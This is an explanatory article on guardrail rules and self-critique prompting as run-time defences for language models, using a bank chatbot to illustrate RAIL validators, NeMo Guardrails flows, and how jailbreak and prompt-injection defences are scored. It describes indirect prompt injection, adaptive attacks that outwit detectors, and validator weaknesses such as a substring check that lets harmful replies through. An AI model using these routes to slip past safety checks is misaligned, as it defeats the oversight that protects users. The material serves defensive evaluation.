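# Guardrail specifications and self-critique prompting as safety defences for generative models

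## What rails and self-critique are, and how such defences are scored

Guardrail specifications and self-critique prompting are two ways to keep a generative AI model from producing harmful output without retraining it. With guardrails, a developer writes rules (rails) on what may enter or leave the model, and software enforces them while people use it. Self-critique is a form of reflection, in which a prompt directs a model to examine its input, reasoning or output. According to *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), the reasons to work from outside the model are that retraining is expensive and that some companies keep their models closed. Most of the research concerns language models, the kind behind chat assistants.

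A bank might put a chat assistant on its website that runs on a language model. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (Ayyamperumal and Ge, 2024) describes such a model as a probabilistic next-word predictor. Given some text, the model estimates what is likely to come next, adds a word or part of a word, and repeats until it has a full reply. The bank's developers put a system prompt ahead of every conversation, with standing instructions that set the assistant's role and tone and perhaps some limits, such as keeping to accounts and fees. The company that built the model has also given it safety training, adjusting the model's internal numbers using examples or ratings of good and bad replies until it refused most harmful requests.

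A user asks the assistant for an email that would trick the bank's customers into giving away their passwords, and the model refuses. The user then sends a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model break its safety rules, and the model starts writing the email.

An attacker can manipulate an assistant without talking to it, by hiding instructions in web pages the assistant opens or letters that customers upload. The model receives the customer's question and the document as one run of text, and may follow the hidden instructions. This is called an indirect prompt injection, and it can be hard to notice. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injections in web pages, 194 of the attacks made an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) change something it should have left alone. In 182 of those cases the agent also finished the user's legitimate task, so a user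 who checked only whether the job was done would have found nothing wrong.

### Where a defence can act

The bank can intervene before the model runs by using an input rail to check the customer's message. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, a guide to the company's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, such a rail can reject the message, which stops all further processing, or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. Retrieval rails do the same for documents, so they are the natural place to look for an injection. Stopping an attack this early avoids running the model. But the check can use only the request, so it has to flag messages that might lead to a harmful reply, including many that the model would have refused anyway.

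Developers can also write safety instructions into the system prompt or add a reminder close to the customer's message. NVIDIA's toolkit includes dialog rails, which steer the conversation and affect how the software prompts the model. Prompt instructions make the model more likely to refuse, but they don't block anything themselves.

A defence can also work while the model is writing. The guard in *PGuard* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses the numbers the model computes internally at each position in the text to estimate a probability for every category of risk. It raises a flag when any of these probabilities passes a set threshold. It checks the prompt as the model processes it and then the reply as the model writes it, so in principle the software could cut the phishing email off after a sentence. A bank that rents its model over the internet usually cannot access those internal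 numbers, so it could not run such a guard itself.

The last checks apply to the finished reply. An output rail can block or edit it, and a model can examine or rewrite it. These checks work on the actual text instead of a forecast of it, but by then the bank has paid for the reply, and the customer has to wait. If the assistant can also move money, its calls to outside tools need checking too. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists execution rails, which validate these calls along with their arguments and results. The same page describes input and output rails as the most common kinds.

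These defences supplement safety training. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) call the limits that training puts into a model "embedded" rails and the ones that developers add at run time "programmable" rails. They advise against relying on their toolkit alone, especially for safety. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes the same idea as defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one fails.

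### Telling rails from reflection

Both families can act at several of these points, so they are easier to tell apart by who states the rule, what judges whether a text breaks it, and what happens next.

A rail is a developer's rule written in a form that software can process, such as RAIL (Reliable AI Markup Language), the XML format of the Guardrails AI library. In a banking example from Guardrails AI's *Use Guardrails via RAIL*, a model extracts fees and interest rates from a document. Among other things, the specification requires each fee's name to be two words long. A validator, which is code or a model that decides whether an output meets one rule, checks the name. If the name fails, the library takes the action the developer specified. In this example it re-asks, which means it sends the model the reason for the failure and requests another output. The developer could instead have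 had the library drop the field, return nothing or raise an error.

In defences based on reflection, the rule may be a single word. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) puts a finished reply into a new prompt and asks a model whether it contains harmful content. The prompt doesn't define "harmful", so the method relies on what the model learned about the word in training. The model that judges the reply can be another copy of the one that wrote it. Self-examination of this kind produces a verdict, which other software has to act on. In self-critique, the model writes an account of the reply's faults and usually then rewrites it, so the model that produced the fault also repairs it.

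| Defence | Who states the rule | What judges a breach | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word rule in RAIL | The developer, in XML | Code | The action the developer chose, such as a re-ask |
| Moderation rail in NeMo Guardrails | The developer, in a script and a prompt | A prompted model | A fixed message takes the place of the reply |
| LLM Self Defense | The developer, in a one-line question | A prompted model | A filter withholds the reply |
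| Critique and revision in Constitutional AI | The developer, in a short list of principles | The model that wrote the reply | The same model rewrites it |

The second row shows that the two families overlap. Rebedea and colleagues built their moderation rails as yes/no questions to a language model. The script around the question is a rail, since it fixes when the check runs and what the customer gets if the check fails. But the check itself is self-examination, the same kind of question that Phute and colleagues ask. The Guardrails AI library has the same mixture. On PyPI, the public index of Python packages, a validator that passes only text in all capitals is listed near one that uses a version of Google's Gemma model to moderate prompts against a written policy. When a check is called a rail, readers can therefore infer that software enforces its consequences, but little about how reliable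 its judgement is.

How reliable a guard can be depends partly on the rule it enforces. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for models that can produce any finite string of text, a guard that runs as a computer program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. Code can count words, so the two-word rule meets this condition. Nobody has a procedure that settles every case of "no help to fraudsters", and in practice a classifier or a prompted model enforces that rule with some rate of error. The proof gives no estimate of that rate, as the paper points out. An imperfect guard could still be right nearly always, and testing is needed to find out whether it is.

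The methods in the table all date from a short period. In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a model criticised and revised its own replies against written principles. They used the revised replies as training data, so the self-critique took place before any customer used the model. Checks at run time followed in 2023. Guardrails AI launched its library that year, according to a company statement carried by TMCnet (2024). NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails as open source on 25 April, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023) reported the same day, and LLM Self Defense appeared in August.

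### How tests score a defence

Suppose the bank's testers send 100 jailbreaks to the assistant with no rails and get 30 harmful replies. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in the harmful result, is 30%. They then add an input rail and send the same 100 again. The rail flags 60, including 24 of the 30 that worked before. That leaves six harmful replies, so the attack success rate falls to 6%, assuming the model answers the same way both times, which it may not.

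The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that the defence flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The attack success rate is only 6% because the model itself refused 34 of the 40 jailbreaks that got past the rail. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of jailbreak guardrails, counts an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the reply is also harmful. It separately reports the share of attacks that pass the guardrail, which would be 40% in the bank's case. Without that figure, or the 30% from the test with no rails, a reader cannot tell how much of the protection came from the rail.

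Scoring also requires deciding which replies count as harmful. In Wang and colleagues' definition, a classifier decides this, so its mistakes directly affect the attack success rate.

A rail that blocked every message would have a true positive rate of 100% but would be useless. Defences are therefore also scored on their false positive rate, the share of harmless items they wrongly flag. If the bank's testers send 1,000 ordinary questions and the rail flags 20, the rate is 2%. Whether 2% is tolerable depends on the mix of traffic. With 100,000 ordinary messages and 100 jailbreaks a day, the rail would flag 2,000 ordinary messages and 60 jailbreaks, so about 97% of the flagged messages would come from legitimate customers. Many detectors, including PGuard, produce a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages,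 so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

The size of the test matters too. Phute and colleagues used 50 harmful and 50 benign replies from each of two models. When GPT-3.5 judged its own replies, with the question placed after the text, it flagged 49 of the 50 harmful ones (98%) and none of the benign ones. One reply more or less would have changed that rate by two percentage points. The paper's claim that the method cuts attack success to "virtually 0" rests on samples of this size and on attacks that were not designed to evade the filter.

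That last condition probably matters most. Researchers prepare static attacks without knowledge of the defence, whereas they tailor adaptive attacks to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses automatic procedures that revise the injection based on the results of each attempt, with no access to the model's internals. These procedures achieved success rates of up to 50% against defences that had low attack success rates on fixed attacks. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, drawn from ones where the model was vulnerable, so the 50% figure should not be read as an estimate for attacks in general.

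*BrowseSafe++* tests a detector that checks each web page before an agent reads it and replaces suspicious pages with a notice. In a static test, the detector blocked 94.53% of the original injection pages. An attacker was then allowed up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, and succeeded on 93.55% of the tasks without the detector and 84.18% with it. Of the 862 successes with the detector, 848 came from pages it had let through.

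Repeated attempts explain part of the gap. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 64 attempts would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the rate will be higher for an attacker who learns from failures and lower for one who keeps sending near-copies of a blocked page. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with the number of attempts.

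Adaptive attacks do not always defeat a defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that operates outside the model, in three simulated applications, one of them for banking. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, and a hand-made adaptive attack only 2.6%. The paper limits its claim of robustness to this particular attack. The adaptive attack's lower success rate also suggests that a better one may exist. A real attacker would use whichever of the two worked better, so 4.2% is the fairer figure for Progent in that test.

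## Output specifications in RAIL: checking a reply and asking again

The bank's two-word rule for fee names is in a RAIL file, a text file that labels its contents with named tags, as a web page does. A developer writes the file once, and the Guardrails AI library applies it to every reply.

### What a RAIL file contains

The file has two main parts. The output element describes the reply that the bank's software needs, and the messages element holds the text that goes to the model. A short file for an assistant that answers questions about fees could look like this:

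```xml
<rail version="0.1">
  <output strict="true">
    <string name="fee_name" description="Name of the fee"
      validators="guardrails/two_words"
      on-fail-guardrails_two_words="reask" />
    <float name="amount" description="Fee in pounds"
      validators="guardrails/valid_range: 0 100"
      on-fail-guardrails_valid_range="refrain" />
    <string name="answer" description="Reply to the customer"
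      validators="guardrails/toxic_language"
      on-fail-guardrails_toxic_language="exception" />
  </output>
  <messages>
    <message role="user">
      Use this fee list: ${fee_list}
      Question: ${question}
      ${output_schema}
      ${gr.json_suffix_prompt}
    </message>
  </messages>
</rail>
```

Each element inside the output element defines one field of the reply. Its tag gives the field's type, so the fee name has to be text (a string) and the amount a decimal number (a float). Other types cover whole numbers, true/false values and email addresses. Lists and objects can contain further fields, so a developer can ask for a list of fees, each with its own name and amount.

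The name attribute sets the field's label in the reply, and the description attribute describes what the model should put there. The validators attribute lists the rules for the field, and an on-fail attribute sets the action to take for each rule the reply breaks. The bank can therefore ask the model again when a fee name is too long but stop when the answer is toxic.

The items that start with a dollar sign are placeholders. The bank's software fills two of them with the fee list and the customer's question. The library fills the other two with a description of the fields and a ready-made instruction to return only valid JSON, a common text format for labelled data.

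The strict setting in the second line, when true, makes the library raise an error if a file contains a type or rule it doesn't support. By default, according to Guardrails AI's documentation, the library raises no error, treats an unsupported type as text and runs no quality checks on the field. If the developer misspelt the toxicity rule, the bank could believe it had a toxicity check when it had none. The unsupported rule still goes into the description that the model receives, so the model might follow it anyway, which would make the mistake harder to notice.

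### One call, from prompt to verdict

The bank's software loads the file into a Guard, the library's object for managing checks, and calls the model through it. The library compiles the output element into text for the prompt and removes the on-fail attributes, so the prompt doesn't include what happens when a reply breaks a rule. In the documentation's example, the compiled text also omits the list of validators. To get the two-word limit into the prompt, a developer should therefore put it in the description, which the file above doesn't do. Earlier versions sometimes added formatting instructions to prompts automatically, but according to the Guardrails AI migration guide, developers have had to include the placeholders themselves since version 0.6.

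Suppose a customer asks what it costs to send money abroad, and the model returns this:

```json
{"fee_name": "International transfer fee",
 "amount": 15,
 "answer": "Sending money abroad costs £15."}
```

The library parses the reply by reading it as JSON and checking for the expected fields and types. According to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the library treats a reply with the wrong structure like a failed connection and calls the model again, waiting longer between attempts. This reply parses, so the validators run. The amount is within range and the answer is polite, but the fee name has three words.

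The file specifies a re-ask, so the library builds a new prompt that includes the validator's error message. Guardrails AI's *Guards* explains that, with a RAIL file, the library requests only the incorrect value by default. The model returns "Transfer fee", the validator passes it, and the bank's software receives the corrected reply.

The library re-asks only once unless the developer sets another limit. If the model had returned "Foreign transfer fee", the library would have stopped and marked the validation as failed. The result can still contain the faulty text, so the bank's software has to check whether validation failed before it shows the customer anything.

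Re-asking is one of seven built-in actions. The table applies each to the three-word fee name. The last column shows which ones Guardrails AI lists as working with streaming, where the customer sees the reply while the model is still writing it.

| Action | Result for the three-word fee name | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| reask | The model receives the reason and writes the name again | No |
| fix | Code keeps the first two words, "International transfer" | No |
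| filter | The library drops the name and returns the other fields | No |
| refrain | The library returns no reply at all | No |
| noop | The library logs the failure and returns the reply unchanged | Yes |
| exception | The library raises an error for the bank's software to handle | Yes |
| fix_reask | Code shortens the name and the validator runs again; the library re-asks only if that fails | No |

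An automatic fix can satisfy a rule without solving the problem behind it. In an example from Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, a simple toxicity validator checks the reply "damn you!". The fix action removes the offending word and returns "you!", which is still not a polite answer to a customer. Fixes work better for personal data. In another example from Guardrails AI, the validator replaces a name and an email address with placeholders and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Guardrails AI also notes in its guide to these actions that some validators have no fix.

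The noop action blocks nothing, so it is useful for trying out a rule on live traffic. But until version 0.6 it was also the default, so a validator with no stated action would log a toxic reply and let it through. The default is now to raise an exception. For more complex applications, Guardrails AI recommends exceptions over re-asks and fixes, because the developer's code can then respond differently to different failures. The bank could show a fixed message after a toxic reply and pass the customer to staff after a wrong amount.

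### Which rules can be guaranteed

A program can count words, measure length, compare a number with a limit, search for a banned name or check that text matches a pattern. In an example from Guardrails AI, a validator for American phone numbers accepts 123-456-7890 and rejects 1234-789-0000. If the code is correct, every reply that passes obeys the rule, however an attacker phrases the request.

This guarantee has two limits. The model may fail on every attempt, leaving the customer without a valid reply. The guarantee also covers only the rule as the developer wrote it, so a search for a competitor's name will miss a misspelling or a description such as "the bank across the road".

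The RAIL documentation also gives bias-free text and bug-free code as examples of quality criteria, and a developer can add a toxicity rule to the file as easily as a word limit. But checking such rules, like checking "no help to fraudsters", requires a classifier or a prompted model, and both make mistakes. The simple validator in the "damn you!" example seems to avoid this by looking for forbidden words. Code can enforce a word list perfectly, but an insult made of ordinary words would still pass.

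Developers can also use grammar-constrained decoding to guarantee the form of a reply while the model is writing it. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings of text are valid. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software sets the probability of any token that could not lead to a valid reply to zero, then picks from the rest. After the label "amount", for example, it would allow a digit but not a letter. It repeats this until the grammar allows the reply to end.

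The finished reply is then certain to parse, unless a length limit cuts it off. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, so a bank that rents its model can use the method only if the provider supports it. The Guardrails AI library can use Jsonformer, a related tool that writes the brackets and field names itself and has the model generate only the values.

A grammar could also enforce the two-word rule or restrict a field to a few listed options. But it cannot ensure that £15 is the right fee, or keep a phishing email out of a field that accepts any string. A strict grammar can even interfere with safety training, because if every field must be a number or one of a few options, the model cannot write a refusal unless the developer includes one among the options.

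### What re-asking does to safety

Re-asking is harmless when code can check the rule exactly, because a reply that breaks the rule never passes. If the validator makes mistakes, each new attempt is another chance for it to accept a harmful reply.

Suppose a share *h* of the model's replies to some kind of request is harmful. The validator misses a share *m* of the harmful replies and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the harmless ones. On any one attempt, a harmful reply passes with probability *hm*, and a harmless reply passes with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*). The chance that something passes, *s*, is the sum of the two:

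*s* = *hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)

If the bank refuses at the first failure, harm reaches the customer at rate *hm*. If it re-asks instead, there is a second attempt with probability 1 − *s*, a third with probability (1 − *s*)², and so on. Each attempt that takes place delivers harm with probability *hm*. Adding them up gives

*hm* × [1 + (1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*)² + …] = *hm* / *s* = *hm* / (*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*))

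With *h* = 0.5, *m* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.02, a system that refuses after the first failed check delivers harmful replies to 2.5% of requests, while one that asks again until a reply passes delivers them to 4.9%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the matching formula for correct answers, which gives the highest accuracy a system can reach by sampling until an imperfect checker accepts an answer.

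The effect depends heavily on how often the model's replies are harmful. The table keeps the same validator and varies *h*.

| Harmful share of replies | Refuse at first failure | Re-ask once | Re-ask until something passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 8.4% | 31.5% |

For ordinary customers, re-asking makes almost no difference to safety. Against a jailbreak that works nine times out of ten, unlimited re-asking raises the rate of harm sevenfold, because the model keeps producing harmful replies until the validator misses one. The library's default of a single re-ask avoids most of that increase but still nearly doubles the rate.

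Refusing has a drawback too, because it leaves 48.5% of requests unanswered at *h* = 0.5. The harmful share of delivered replies is 4.9% under either policy, so refusing reduces harm only by delivering fewer replies. An attacker can also resend a refused request, which has much the same effect as a re-ask. The benefit of refusing therefore depends on whether the bank limits repeated attempts.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent and that *h*, *m* and *f* stay the same from one attempt to the next. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found evidence against this in programming. They had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a small set of tests, then ran a larger set to find which accepted programs were wrong. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. The models solved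 easy tasks within a few tries, so the later attempts were mostly on hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best limit on the number of attempts. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free. If wrong programs do enough harm, the best number of attempts is zero. They tested only code, and their checker never rejected a correct program, so the exact numbers don't carry over to a toxicity validator.

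The same sorting should happen with harmful requests, though. Suppose 10% of the model's replies are harmful for half of the requests, and 90% are harmful for the other half. The average is still 50%, and refusing at the first failure still delivers harm on 2.5% of requests. But re-asking until a reply passes now delivers harm on 16% of requests instead of 4.9%, because most of the re-asks go to the requests where the model does worst.

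A re-ask also adds the reason the last reply failed to the prompt. This could lower *h* if the model corrects the fault. But if the prompt shows which words triggered the toxicity check, the model may write the same insult in other words, which would raise *m*. The formula covers neither case, so a developer would have to measure the harmful share after a re-ask separately.

Running the validator several times on each reply and taking the majority verdict lowers *m* if the validator's mistakes are random, but it may consistently accept some wrong replies. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* constructs an example in which 40% of answers are correct and the checker accepts 90% of those. Of the wrong answers, 60% pass any single check three times out of four, and the rest pass one time in twenty. A single check accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over very many checks accepts 60%, because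 the wrong answers that usually pass one check always pass the vote. The share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 56% to 50%.

### RAIL files and ready-made validators today

RAIL is now one of several ways to set up a Guard. By September 2023, Guardrails AI (2023) also let developers describe the output with Pydantic, a Python library for defining data structures, or attach validators to a plain-text reply. Pydantic probably appeals to Python developers largely because they can keep the whole specification in ordinary code. The current Guardrails AI reference still lists functions for loading a RAIL file, alongside those for Pydantic and plain text. However, LlamaIndex, a framework for building applications on language models, marks its function for loading a RAIL specification from a string as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it.

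Loading a RAIL file was once a security risk. According to *PYSEC-2026-1432* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of software vulnerabilities, versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.9 of the library could run Python code hidden in a malicious XML file. An attacker who persuaded a developer to load such a file could run programs on the developer's machine. Version 0.5.10 fixed the fault.

The ready-made validators have moved twice. Guardrails AI first introduced an online catalogue, the Guardrails Hub, to keep them out of the core library (*Migrating to 0.4.0*). Since version 0.11.0 they have been ordinary packages on PyPI, and existing rules in RAIL files still work because the validators' registered names stayed the same (*Migrating to 0.11.0*). The company also set 6 August 2026 as the closing date for the servers on which it ran some validators' models. A bank that relied on those servers has to run the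 models on its own machines or set up a server for them.

It is harder to tell how well the learned validators work, partly because the companies that publish scores often sell guardrails. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks the company's own Detect Jailbreak validator first for detecting jailbreaks, with a performance score of 0.81. The company also built the benchmark, so an independent group should confirm the score.

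A competitor's test was less favourable to Guardrails AI. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared products from several companies, including their employer, Enkrypt AI. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. Guardrails AI scored between 0.60 and 0.82 on five sets of attacks, against 0.84 to 1.00 for Enkrypt AI's service. On a set that contains only attacks, no flag can be a false alarm, so an F1 score of 0.60 would mean that the guard caught about 43% of them.

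On five test sets for usefulness and false alarms, Guardrails AI scored between 0.62 and 0.92. The lowest score came from harmless prompts that resemble attacks, which Kumar and colleagues selected from Guardrails AI's own jailbreak data. If all of those prompts were harmless, a score of 0.62 would mean the guard wrongly flagged about 55% of them. Kumar and colleagues report the product's results under a single name, although its accuracy depends on which validator the developer installs.

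The consultancy Wavestone got a more extreme result in its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, where Guardrails AI marked every prompt as malicious, although about two thirds were legitimate. Wavestone ran all products in their default configuration. Kuamr and colleagues must have used a different setup, since a guard that flags everything could not score 0.92 on ordinary user questions, as Guardrails AI did in their test. The choice of validator and settings probably explains much of the difference, so the bank cannot use either set of scores to predict how its own configuration would perform.

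## Rules for a whole conversation: NeMo Guardrails and Colang

A RAIL file describes a single reply. It cannot state how a conversation should go, for instance that the assistant should decline when a customer asks for investment advice and offer a call with an adviser. NVIDIA designed NeMo Guardrails for such rules. The toolkit runs between the customer and the model. It receives each message first, then controls what the model sees, how often the model is called and what the customer gets back.

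Developers write the rules in Colang, a small language that mixes English with the layout of Python code. The bank's rule could look like this:

```
define user ask for investment advice
  "Which shares should I buy?"
  "Is now a good time to invest in gold?"
  "Should I move my pension into funds?"

define bot decline investment advice
  "I can't advise on investments, but I can book a call with an adviser."

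define flow
  user ask for investment advice
  bot decline investment advice
```

The first block names a kind of message and gives three examples. The name, "ask for investment advice", is a canonical form, a short standard paraphrase of what a message means. The second block names a reply and sets its wording. The last block is a flow, a pattern for the conversation to follow, which here pairs the question with the refusal. Rebedea and colleagues call such rules topical rails because they control how the assistant handles particular subjects.

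### From a message to a reply in three stages

Suppose a customer writes, "My savings earn nothing. Would I do better with gold?" The software must first assign the message a canonical form. It has already turned every example in the Colang file into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It converts the customer's message the same way and finds the five closest examples. It puts these into a prompt with general instructions, a sample conversation and the current conversation, as NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* shows. The model then supplies the canonical form of the last message, which will probably be "ask for investment advice" because one of the stored examples is about gold.

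The second stage chooses the next step. The software finds a flow that matches the canonical form, so the next step is "decline investment advice". If no flow matched, the software would ask the model to propose a step. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant with a written flow for booking bus tickets. If a user wants a flight instead, the model should come up with a similar flow.

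In the third stage, the software produces the reply. The bank has fixed the wording of the refusal, so the customer receives it word for word. Otherwise, the model would write the refusal itself.

The question about gold therefore needs only one call to the model, and the model never writes about gold. Messages without a flow take longer. In NVIDIA's guide, a greeting with a written flow and fixed replies took one call and 0.48 seconds, while "What is the capital of France?" took three calls and 1.79 seconds. Rebedea and colleagues put the latency and cost of the three-stage process at about three times those of an ordinary call. The calls must run in sequence because each depends on the previous result. NVIDIA has since added an option to get all three answers in a single call. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance*, this gave similar accuracy in most cases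 with text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model.

NVIDIA's tutorial *Topical Rails* shows what a flow can add to instructions in the system prompt. The demonstration assistant answers staff questions about a company, and its general instructions were enough for it to refuse a plain question about apple pie. When the user claimed that company policy included two apple pie recipes, the assistant started to cooperate. After NVIDIA added a flow for cooking questions, the same message received the canonical form "ask about cooking", and the assistant refused. The tutorial didn't fix the wording of the refusal, so the model wrote its own, which repeated the user's claim that the company allows cooking in its kitchen. The exchange took four calls and 3.04 seconds, including a moderation check at each end. This is only a demonstration, and NVIDIA chose the forbidden topic to suit the message.

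### When a message gets the wrong canonical form

A topical rail works only if the first stage assigns the right canonical form. Suppose the customer asks, "What's your savings rate, and would gold beat it?" The model might reasonably label this "ask about savings rates". The investment flow would then not start, and the assistant might answer both halves of the question.

The model can also interpret a message correctly but give it the wrong name. Older chatbots choose from a fixed list of intents (the purposes a message can have), whereas here the model writes the canonical form itself. It might write "ask about investing", which no flow in the bank's file uses. Developers can have the software replace such a form with the most similar existing one if their similarity exceeds a set threshold.

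Rebedea and colleagues tested the first stage on 231 banking questions, with at most three for each of 77 intents. The table shows the share that received the right canonical form.

| Model | Stored examples per intent | Exact match | With similarity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | All available | 77% | 82% |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 | 65% | Not reported |
| text-davinci-003 | 1 | 50% | Not reported |
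| gpt-3.5-turbo | All available | 38% | 73% |
| falcon-7b-instruct | All available | 70% | 76% |

gpt-3.5-turbo scored low largely because of how it named the forms, since similarity matching nearly doubled its score. In March 2024, NVIDIA added results for two Google models, and the better one, text-bison, reached 92%. It still assigned the wrong form to about one message in twelve, although the test used ordinary, undisguised banking questions.

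Some of these errors do no harm. With exact matching, text-davinci-003 found the right canonical form for 77% of messages but the right next step for 83%, so the second stage made up for some of the mistakes. The 77 intents are also finely divided. A bank that only needs to tell investment advice from everything else has an easier task, because confusing two kinds of card question wouldn't matter.

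The number of examples is a bigger worry. With one stored example per intent, text-davinci-003 got only half the messages right. In its tutorial, NVIDIA gives one example for each forbidden topic, for simplicity, and warns that performance depends strongly on the number and quality of the examples. A developer who copied the tutorial unchanged would be using the weakest of the three text-davinci-003 settings in the table.

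When no flow matches, the software lets the model choose what to do, and the model usually answers. A list of forbidden topics therefore doesn't cover topics the developers forgot or messages the first stage misclassifies. For those, the bank depends on its system prompt, its moderation rails and the model's training.

### Moderation rails and the 200-prompt test

Moderation rails check every message and every reply, regardless of the message's canonical form. In the 2023 version, the input rail, also called the jailbreak rail, uses a yes/no question to check whether the user's message would lead a model to break moderation policies. The output rail checks the reply with the question, "Is this output legal, ethical and not harmful to any person?"

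The software then has to interpret the answer. In the code that Rebedea and colleagues printed for the output rail, a Python function allows the reply unless the answer contains the letters "no", even inside another word. The answer "I cannot say" would therefore block the reply, but "This is harmful" would let it through. Models usually answer yes or no when asked to, so this may rarely matter.

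Rebedea and colleagues tested the rails on 200 prompts. Half were prompts with the highest success rating from a collection that Anthropic had made by having people try to provoke bad replies. The other half were genuine requests for help.

| Set-up | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 alone | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 with the input rail | 87% | 3% |
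| text-davinci-003 with both rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo alone | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo with both rails | About 99% | 2% |

A prompt counts as blocked if either a rail or the model itself refuses it. For text-davinci-003, which refused little on its own, the rails did most of the blocking. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the rails blocked about six more harmful prompts out of 100, but also two helpful ones. These numbers are small, and the harmful prompts came from an existing collection, so they weren't written to get past these rails. The test is good evidence that a yes/no question could make up for weak safety training in 2023. But both models are long out of date, so it is weak evidence of what the same question would add to a current model.

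NVIDIA's documentation reports lower figures from June 2023, again with 100 harmful prompts. The yes/no rails blocked 80% of them with text-davinci-003 and 70% with gpt-3.5-turbo. The 70% is below the 93% that gpt-3.5-turbo had refused without rails, so the documentation probably counts only what the rails flagged, not the model's own refusals. The prompts also differed, because NVIDIA sampled from the whole collection and not just from the highest-rated prompts.

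When NVIDIA later tested Google's gemini-1.0-pro, the rails blocked 63% of the harmful prompts, and Google's service returned an error on another 36% when it received the yes/no question. NVIDIA reported the errors separately because it was unsure whether to count them as successful moderation. An application that blocks a message after an error would have stopped 99% of the prompts, compared with 63% for one that carries on.

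Rebedea and colleagues advise against using the toolkit alone for safety. They offer their sample applications only to demonstrate how to build rails, and recommend that developers strengthen them before relying on them. They also hoped to supplement the yes/no prompts with models customised for particular checks.

### Guard models in place of yes/no questions

NVIDIA now supplies such guard models for content safety, jailbreak detection and topic control, and argues that small models suit this work better because they respond faster. The topic-control model works the opposite way to the investment flow. In NVIDIA's *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM*, the developer lists the topics that the assistant may discuss, so the bank doesn't have to think of every forbidden one. Developers can also still use the older method of yes/no rails. According to NVIDIA's *Release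 Notes*, since version 0.24.0 they can run several in a row, each with its own prompt and model.

An early comparison suggests that a guard model makes different kinds of mistakes from a prompted one. In January 2024, NVIDIA tested Meta's Llama Guard against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it gave a longer version of the yes/no prompt. One test set, ToxicChat, has 10,165 user messages, of which 730 are harmful. The prompted model caught 85% of the harmful messages and Llama Guard caught 44%. But judging from NVIDIA's figures, the prompted model also flagged about 35% of the harmless messages, compared with less than 2% for Llama Guard. NVIDIA called the prompted rail overly defensive. A bank could hardly use a rail that blocked so many harmless messages, but it also might not want one that missed more than half of the harmful ones.

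Specialised models can also check facts, which matters when a reply has the right format but the wrong fee. NeMo Guardrails has a fact-checking rail that compares a reply with the documents the assistant retrieved, such as the bank's fee list. The basic version asks a language model whether those documents support the reply. NVIDIA tested it on 100 supported and 100 unsupported answers. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the rail judged 82.5% of them correctly and took 435 milliseconds per answer on average. AlignScore, a model trained for this task, judged 88.5% correctly in 46 milliseconds, although its time excludes network delays. A prompted general model, gemini-1.0-pro, was the most accurate at 92.5% but also the slowest at 705 milliseconds.

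NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* covers a more recent set of guard models. NVIDIA gave 215 test interactions to a company assistant based on Llama 3.1 70B, then added the guard models one after another.

| Set-up | Policy violations detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions and company documents only | 75.0% | 0.91 s |
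| Content-safety checks on input and output added | 83.0% | 1.29 s |
| Jailbreak detection added | 89.1% | 1.36 s |
| Topic control added | 98.9% | 1.44 s |

All the guards together added about half a second, or 58%, to the response time. The 2023 dialogue process had tripled it, but that process also steered the conversation. Topic control brought the largest single gain, nearly ten percentage points, so much of the test probably consisted of off-topic requests rather than attacks.

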